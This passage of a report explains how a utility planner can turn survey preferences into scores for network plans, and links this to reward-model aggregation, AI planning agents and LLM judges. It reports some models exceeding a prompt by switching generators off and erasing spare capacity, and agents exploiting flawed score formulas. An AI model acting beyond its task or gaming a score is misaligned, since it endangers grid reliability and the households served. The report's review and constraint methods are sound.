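Plan B drops from second to a distant third because its eight-hour gap is the worst in the survey. This penalty depends partly on where the survey's range ended. If the range had run to ten hours, with the same value per hour, Plan B would have scored 0.44 and Plan C 0.40, putting Plan B second again. A planner using such a score should set the zero point at a level that people consider unacceptable, not at the end of a range chosen for statistical reasons.

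In Bochum, the cheapest design ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. No design was in every stakeholder's top 10 percent, although all the top designs used geothermal heat and waste heat from the data center at full capacity. The stakeholders' rankings didn't divide along institutional lines. Eleven people at one university are too few to show what the public thinks about compensation, and the value of γ is a rough approximation. But the planner shouldn't assume that her customers accept full compensation just because it is built into the standard logit. She can test whether they do with the interaction term between *R* and *G*.

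### The chance that each plan is best

A ranking based on point estimates hides how easily it could change. The planner can carry the estimation error through to the ranking by simulation:

1. Draw a new sample of respondents from the original one, with replacement, keeping each person's answers together.
2. Estimate the class sizes and coefficients again.
3. Score the plans under one aggregation rule and record the winner.
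4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report how often each plan won.

She should repeat the exercise for every rule still under discussion. With an additive formula, each average gives a price for an hour of outage and a price for an hour of gap. These prices are $2.00 and $0.50 under average utility, and $2.86 and $1.14 under average dollars. Suppose that under both rules the standard error is $0.50 for the outage price and $0.30 for the gap price, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

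| Rule | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Average dollars | 10% | 3% | 87% |

Here the choice of rule matters more than the sampling error. A larger survey would push the first row toward Plan A and the second toward Plan C, so more data would sharpen the disagreement. The 74 percent is the chance, given the model, that Plan A has the highest average utility, not the share of people who support it.

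The size of a possible mistake matters as well as its probability. Under the average utility rule, choosing Plan A over Plan C would cost each household an average of about 12 cents a month across the simulated surveys, because Plan C is usually worse and rarely much better. Choosing Plan C instead would cost about $1.62.

The dollar rule is probably less certain than the table suggests. Class 2's bill coefficient is only −0.04, and in samples where it is −0.02, every dollar value in that class doubles. The engineers' forecasts are also uncertain. Bergup and colleagues gave most of their attributes an error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the forecast, and the planner could draw each plan's outage hours the same way.

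### The same choice inside a reward model

The standard reward model for language models is a logit like the planner's, so developers who train one also use a single set of coefficients to represent everyone who answered, though they seldom state this choice about aggregation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that, when the score is linear in the features of a response, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. The planner's model has three features, while a model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096.

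Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this pooling does when people differ in ways the data don't record. They proved that the reward model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. The reason is visible in the fitting. At the best fit (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores), each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one:

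Σ_b P(a beats b) = Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

The right side rises with the score r_a, so the option with the higher average win rate must get the higher score. The proof assumes that each option can take any score and that every pair is equally likely to appear.

An option's Borda score depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the members of each class always choose the plan they like better. Plan A then beats Plan B every time and Plan C 60 percent of the time, for an average of 80 percent. Plan C averages 40 percent and Plan B 30. The planner then adds three copies of Plan C that cost $8.50, $9.00 and $9.50. Everyone prefers the original to the copies, but class 2 prefers the copies to Plan A. Plan C's average rises to 76 percent and Plan A's falls to 68, so Plan C now ranks first even though 60 percent of people still prefer Plan A to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable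 Social Choice* lists this as a known failure of Borda, which can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. The few who need the grants care a great deal about hearing of them, but each comparison records only which answer a person preferred, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

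*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same bias as a set of weights. When the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled coefficients point in the same direction as a weighted average of the individual ones. Each person's weight is their average value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose a given option. Survey designers use the same quantity to measure how informative an answer is. People who are nearly certain of their choices therefore get almost no weight. If 70 percent of people prefer one option by 1 unit and 30 percent prefer the other by 10 units, the first option still wins 51 percent of comparisons and gets the higher score, although its average utility is 2.3 units lower.

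This bias is small for the planner because her respondents' choices are close to even. The average utility that Aouad and colleagues want to recover is one of the rules in her table.

### What newer methods achieve

Aouad and colleagues propose training the score to get the direction of as many choices as possible right, instead of fitting the probability of each choice. If tastes are spread symmetrically around their average, as in a mixed logit with normal coefficients, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In their test, GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people, based on interviews with real Americans, and compared chatbot answers as each of them. Compared with the standard method, the new one reduced the angle between the estimated and true average coefficients from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12 to 8 percent. A latent class model with two classes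 also beat the standard method, but performance got worse with three or five classes. Real people's choices may be less regular than those simulated by one language model.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the loss can get using distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves in the worst case. If each person gives one comparison, and would pick the best possible option over the worst 99.3 percent of the time, the paper's formula gives a distortion of at least 2.5 for every method. No method can then guarantee more than about 39 percent of the best achievable average. When people choose very decisively, the standard method's worst case is at least twice as bad as that of Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. In the planner's example, Nash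 learning would choose Plan A with or without the copies of Plan C. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

Letting preferences vary doesn't always help. The 11.2-point gain that Imai and colleagues reported was on PRISM, a dataset built to capture disagreement. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, where they expected less disagreement, the same version of their method had a win rate of 58.2 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for standard training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in both tests.

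Siththaranjan and colleagues used a rule closer to a worst-off rule. Their model, trained on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, estimates a range of scores for each response and ranks responses by the bottom 1 percent of that range. They tested it on pairs containing a safe answer and a harmful one that a user had tricked a model into giving. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 percent of pairs, compared with 13.4 percent when ranking by the bottom 1 percent. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

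Other researchers wait longer before combining the preferences of different groups or individuals. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives guarantees that compare each group's welfare with the best that group could have had. For the planner, that would mean judging a plan by how much worse off class 1 is than under Plan A, its best option, and how much worse off class 2 is than under Plan C, its best option. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a process that fits a separate reward function for each person and combines these functions through a jury, so the aggregation rule is at least explicit.

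*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses the missing information about intensity by using response times to estimate average utility from anonymous answers, on the theory that strong preferences produce quick decisions. The planner's online survey could record response times with almost no extra effort. But a household may answer in three seconds because it cares deeply about the gap or because it didn't read that row.

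## Scoring plans that an AI has generated

Once the planner has chosen a rule for combining her customers' preferences, she can score any plan whose bill, outage and gap her engineers can forecast. So far she has had only a few plans to score, but an AI agent could generate hundreds and keep revising them as long as their scores rise. A small flaw in the formula would then matter much more, because a search for high scores also finds plans that the formula scores too highly.

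### What planning agents do

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, had language models plan electricity supply for New York, the US Midwest, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil. They ran 40 searches with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, working either as a single agent or as a team of specialists. Each search followed the same steps:

1. The agents proposed which technologies to allow and how much of each, how to operate storage, and whether to upgrade local lines.
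2. An optimization program chose investments within those bounds and simulated every hour of a year.
3. Another program checked voltages and currents on typical local lines.
4. The agents read the results and either revised the design or stopped.
5. Separate software kept the cheapest design that had passed every check, including a cap on annual carbon emissions that the agents couldn't change.

All 40 searches ended with a design that passed. Within each scenario, the costs of the four designs differed by less than 0.3 percent, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the optimization program. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing their agents with a fixed sequence of checks.

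Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory describe a system that leaves more to people in *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI*, slides that the US energy regulator FERC published from its July 2026 software conference. A planner types a request, and the agent writes code that runs established simulation software. It can then propose remedies for any problems, test them in parallel and draft a report. The system logs every step, and people make the decision. Gao and colleagues reject having a language model do the calculations itself, partly because they think the power sector won't accept black-box answers. They also say the field still needs a fair test of agents against experts.

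Utilities mostly use AI for narrower jobs. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes how the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to streamline parts of the process for connecting new projects. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use it to prioritize maintenance and forecast demand, and quotes an expert who thinks most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read or done.

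### Value models that nobody chose

Keeping the cheapest design that passes every check is itself a value model, in which only cost matters once a design is within the limits. The results depend heavily on which limits people include. Lee and colleagues had earlier run the same scenarios with a much looser carbon cap, and 28 of the 40 resulting designs would have broken the later caps. For New York in 2035, the designs under the tighter cap cost about 24 percent more.

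The wording of a prompt may set priorities too. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) tested four language models on a synthetic network based on Illinois. One task was to simulate the loss of single lines and identify the most critical ones, "ranked by cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility". A case is infeasible if no way of running the network satisfies all its limits. That can lead to a blackout, so an engineer would treat it as more serious than a rise in cost.

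All four models found the line whose loss raises costs the most, by 21.6 percent. Two other lines make the network infeasible if they fail. Three of the models found only one of these lines, and the fourth found neither.

Konjicija and Peleš say that the agents put cost before feasibility simply because the prompt listed cost first. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rerunning the task with the order changed. They also suggest that the models didn't search far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines. Their software, AgentiGrid, also favors cost by default. It ranks alternative designs by generation cost unless the user changes the setting, and it treats any goal it can't classify as a request to minimize cost.

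If a planner never specifies how much fairness matters, such a system will still rank the plans, but it will probably give fairness no weight.

### Plans outside the surveyed range

Suppose the planner gives an agent her formula and asks for the highest score it can reach. The agent proposes a new Plan D (not the one in the mixed logit example), with a $1 bill rise, a two-hour average outage and a 15-hour gap:

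V = −0.10 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 − 0.05 × 15 = −1.25

This beats Plan A's −1.30. But households in the worst-served tenth of districts would lose power for 17 hours a year, four more than today. No respondent saw a gap above eight hours, so Plan D's score relies on the formula's assumption that the fifteenth hour of gap bothers people as much as the first. If each hour above eight counted 15 percent more than each hour below it, Plan D would fall behind Plan A. The formula could also penalize Plan D too much, because in the Australian regulator's survey each further hour of an outage mattered less than the one before.

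A search is likely to find plans like this because the formula trades the bill against the gap at a fixed rate. Any change that cuts the bill by a dollar and widens the gap by less than two hours raises the score, however wide the gap already is. The average also doesn't show who loses. In the two-class example, Plan D leaves class 2 worse off than Plan A does, by the equivalent of $16.75 a month.

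The simplest remedy is a range limit. If any of a plan's attributes lies outside the levels in the survey, the software sends the plan to a person instead of scoring it. The planner can also add hard constraints to rule out outcomes that she would not accept for any saving. For example, if she decides that the worst-served tenth must not be worse off than today, she can set a cap of 13 hours, which excludes Plan D.

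She has to set such a cap at a level people would accept, because an optimizer's chosen design often reaches it. In 28 of the 40 searches by Lee and colleagues, the chosen design used the entire carbon budget. The software also has to check every candidate. In the searches with the looser carbon cap, 36 assessments found a design cheaper than one the software had already accepted, but it failed the check on local lines. In one Texas search, removing a line upgrade cut the annual cost by 0.22 percent but caused three hours of low voltage.

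If many promising plans lie outside the range, the planner can extend the survey with new choice tasks built from the generated plans. Her formula predicts that 51 percent of people would choose Plan D over Plan A, or 43 percent if hours of gap above eight count double. Asking 300 new respondents would give a margin of error of about six points, just small enough to tell the two predictions apart.

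### Why the winning plan disappoints

Even within the surveyed range, scores contain errors, and picking the highest score favors plans whose errors raise their scores. Suppose an agent generates 100 plans that are all worth the same to the public, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $2 a month. The largest of the 100 errors is on average 2.51 standard deviations above zero, so the highest score is on average about $5 a month too high.

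| Number of equally good plans | Average error in the winner's score ($ a month) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 |

Generating more plans still helps if some are better than others. Suppose the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of $2. The top scorer among 100 would then appear $7.09 better than the average plan but actually be $3.55 better, so the planner should promise her board only half the apparent gain.

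Errors in the cost data can matter even when an agent proposes few designs. The 40 searches by Lee and colleagues included only 202 requests for a full simulation, about five per search. But in each simulation, an optimizer chose among a huge number of possible investments, and it could exploit those errors just as well as an agent could.

Errors in the survey's coefficients are different because every plan shares them. If the formula undervalues fairness, the search will favor plans that sacrifice it. Plan D is worth $1.50 more a month than today's network, and Plan A is worth $1 more. If the standard errors are again $0.50 for the price of an outage hour and $0.30 for the price of an hour of gap, the standard errors of these differences are $2.58 for Plan D and $1.17 for Plan A.

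One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. With a penalty of half a standard error, Plan A scores $0.42 and Plan D scores $0.21. With a penalty of a full standard error, both scores fall below zero and the planner would build nothing. Because the penalty favors the status quo, she should choose its size before she sees any plans.

Scoring the winning plan on fresh data is a better check. She can estimate the formula from a random half of her respondents, let the agent search with it, and then score the winning plan with a formula estimated from the other half. Her engineers can also simulate the plan again using weather and demand data that the search didn't use. The lucky errors are unlikely to repeat, so the second score is less likely to be inflated. Splitting the sample won't remove a bias that both halves share, such as respondents' tendency to overstate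 what they would pay.

### Harm that no attribute measures

Two plans with the same bill, outage and gap get the same score even if one of them puts diesel generators beside homes in the worst-served districts. Suppose the generators save everyone $1 a month, and the average household would pay $3 a month to avoid the noise and fumes. The formula then favors the generators by $1, although they leave the average household $2 worse off. Engineers who know the area might never suggest them, but an agent maximizing the score isn't penalized for including them.

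Konjicija and Peleš saw something similar when they asked their four models to cut generation costs by adjusting how much each generator produced. It was a trick question, because the network was already running at the lowest cost such adjustments could achieve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead changed which generators were switched on, which the prompt had not asked for, and cut costs by 36.9 and 34.9 percent. The savings were this large because many generators were running below capacity. That spare capacity protects against sudden failures, but the prompt never mentioned it.

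In the study by Lee and colleagues, the designs for Brazil in 2035 had 120 gigawatts of wind power and no batteries. Brazil's published plan has about 50 gigawatts of wind power and 6.6 gigawatts of batteries. Different assumptions explain some of the gap, but the agents' model also leaves out permits and construction schedules. None of the checks tested whether people would accept more than twice the planned wind power.

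The planner can look for missing attributes by asking people to choose between two generated plans that have identical bills, outages and gaps but differ in other ways. She should describe both plans in full and randomize their order. If a clear majority prefers one plan, something outside the formula matters to them. She can then add it to the survey as an attribute or rule it out with a constraint. This works only for features that appear in the descriptions, so engineers and residents should also inspect the leading plans for anything the descriptions omit.

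### Language models as judges

New surveys take time, so some researchers have language models rate the plans in place of the public. This raises the same doubts as simulated survey respondents. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans may also settle on one that the model rates highly even if the public would not.

Yong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Intelli-Planner*, trained a system to assign land uses such as schools, parks and offices in parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. GPT-3.5 played residents, developers and the government, and rated each plan. Its satisfaction score was one of five equally weighted parts of the training reward, along with service, ecology, economy and equity. They also reported this score among their results. In Beijing, their system reached 0.74, compared with 0.67 for a similar system that hadn't trained on satisfaction. The higher score shows that the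 training worked, but not that residents would be happier, and the main experiments didn't check the plans with real residents.

The results give other reasons to distrust the total score. In all three cities, randomly assigned land uses scored higher than the existing neighborhood. Yong and colleagues suggest that the original plans are decades old and may no longer suit current goals. The score may also omit much of what makes a neighborhood work. In Madrid, their system had the highest total but a lower equity score than all four rival planning methods.

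*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to choose between pairs of outcomes for small power networks, in order to find informative test cases for an autonomous system. The researchers measured voltage fairness, cost, service to underserved areas and resilience, but they set the priorities themselves, telling the model in the prompt to put underserved areas first and cost second, and to ignore the rest. They checked the results against a formula they had written by hand to match those instructions. The method found outcomes that fit the prompt, and it found different ones when the researchers described a stakeholder who cared mainly about cost.

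Parashar and colleagues use one model to predict measurable outcomes and another, GPT-4o, to judge them. The planner could keep the first model and replace GPT-4o with her survey formula. They acknowledge that their method needs a complete list of objectives in advance and that a language model's judgments can depend on the prompt.

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 vote on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston. The 27 transit policies on the ballot each combined a low, medium or high fare, sales tax and driver fee. The models generally favored policies similar to those a conventional travel model rated best, but they were more averse to taxes. There were no real votes for comparison, so it is unclear whether this aversion is a bias or a realistic guess about voters. A similar aversion to higher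 bills would distort every dollar value for the planner.

These experiments used older models, and current ones would probably play their roles more convincingly. But without data from real customers, the planner still couldn't tell whether a convincing answer was correct.

### Letting people explore the plans

Residents can also work with the planning model directly. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) tried this in Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement on Svalbard that is moving away from fossil fuels. They calculated 56,050 workable energy systems costing up to 125 percent more than the cheapest. Then 126 residents, about 5 percent of the population, used sliders to set investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen.

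Moving one slider changed the range of the others, so nobody could choose a system that failed to meet demand. The screen showed the effects on prices, emissions, land use and other measures. For every measure except the price of heat, people who said it was a priority chose systems that did better on it, on average, than the systems other people chose.

The residents were much less consistent about cost. The median system they submitted cost 91 percent more than the cheapest, but when asked directly, the median resident accepted only 15 percent more. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the residents may not have understood the extra cost or may not have expected to pay it, since Norway heavily subsidizes the settlement. They recommend showing the cost as a personal bill, as the planner's choice tasks already do. The residents also all started from the same arbitrary system, which may have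 influenced the systems they submitted.

Exploration doesn't remove the researchers' own values either. Vågerö and colleagues chose the weights for one measure on the screen, vulnerability: dependence on imports (50 percent), dependence on weather (20 percent), heat storage (20 percent) and complexity (10 percent). Some participants also wanted options that the sliders didn't offer, including coal, nuclear power and lower demand. Such requests can reveal missing attributes or options that would never come up in a choice task.

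For the network, exploration would work best after scoring. The planner could use her formula to pick a few dozen good but varied plans, all within the limits, and let a panel of customers explore them with the bill shown in dollars. If the panel keeps rejecting the top-scoring plan, she should find out why before she builds it.

### What the UK asked for

Someone still has to turn the public's preferences into limits that software can enforce. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this as part of a £59 million program. The program's original aim was to build AI "gatekeepers" that check other AI systems against a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. A proof that a plan meets its specification is of little use if the specification leaves out what people care about.

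In a call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency therefore offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months. Its requests included:

- ways for representative groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks;
- bargaining methods for cases where people's goals and tolerance for risk can't be reconciled;
- ways to elicit societal risk curves, which relate the number of deaths in an accident to how often such accidents may happen.

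The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six funded teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads one on aggregating safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads another on deliberative specifications.

The program has since changed direction. David Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a program thesis from May 2026, his successor, Ammann, still lists eliciting and aggregating preferences as a leading concern. But the first applications are in cybersecurity, transmission planning is only one of many possible later uses, and the program is due to end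 in late 2027.

The 2024 call also announced a further £1 million for studying the program's effects on society. Applications were expected to open around late 2026. In early December 2026, the only open call on the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was for cybersecurity. The planner can borrow ideas from this work, but it may not produce a finished tool in time for her next investment round.

### What to publish and what to test

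Arizona's utility regulator opened an inquiry in March 2026 into how utilities use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and procurement, according to EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry opinion piece. EEPower advises utilities to record where their data came from, how they tested each model and every change they made to the model. It also recommends a tamper-proof log and human authority over any action that changes the state of the grid.

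A score based on public preferences needs those records and several more. The reviewer should be someone who didn't build the score and should finish testing it before the company uses it to choose a real plan.

| What the builder publishes | What the reviewer tests |
|---|---|
| The choice tasks, the recruitment method and the anonymized answers | Re-estimate the coefficients, and see whether other reasonable models change the winner |
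| The aggregation rule, the people who chose it, and each plan's score for each class | Score the leading plans under other rules |
| The surveyed range of every attribute | Submit a plan outside the range, such as Plan D, and confirm that the software refuses to score it |
| Every hard limit and the reason for it | Show residents plans that only just pass, and ask whether they would accept them |
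| The penalty for uncertainty, with proof that the builder set it before the search | Score the winner again with survey answers and forecasts that the search didn't use |
| Every plan the agent generated, including rejected ones | Count the plans whose scores are too close to the winner's to tell apart |
| The attributes left out of the survey and the reasons | Pay people to find a high-scoring plan that residents would hate |
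| The agent's full instructions, the model version and the log | List the objectives in a different order, run the search again and compare the winners |
| A date for repeating the survey | Put a few of the original tasks to new respondents each year, and look for changes |
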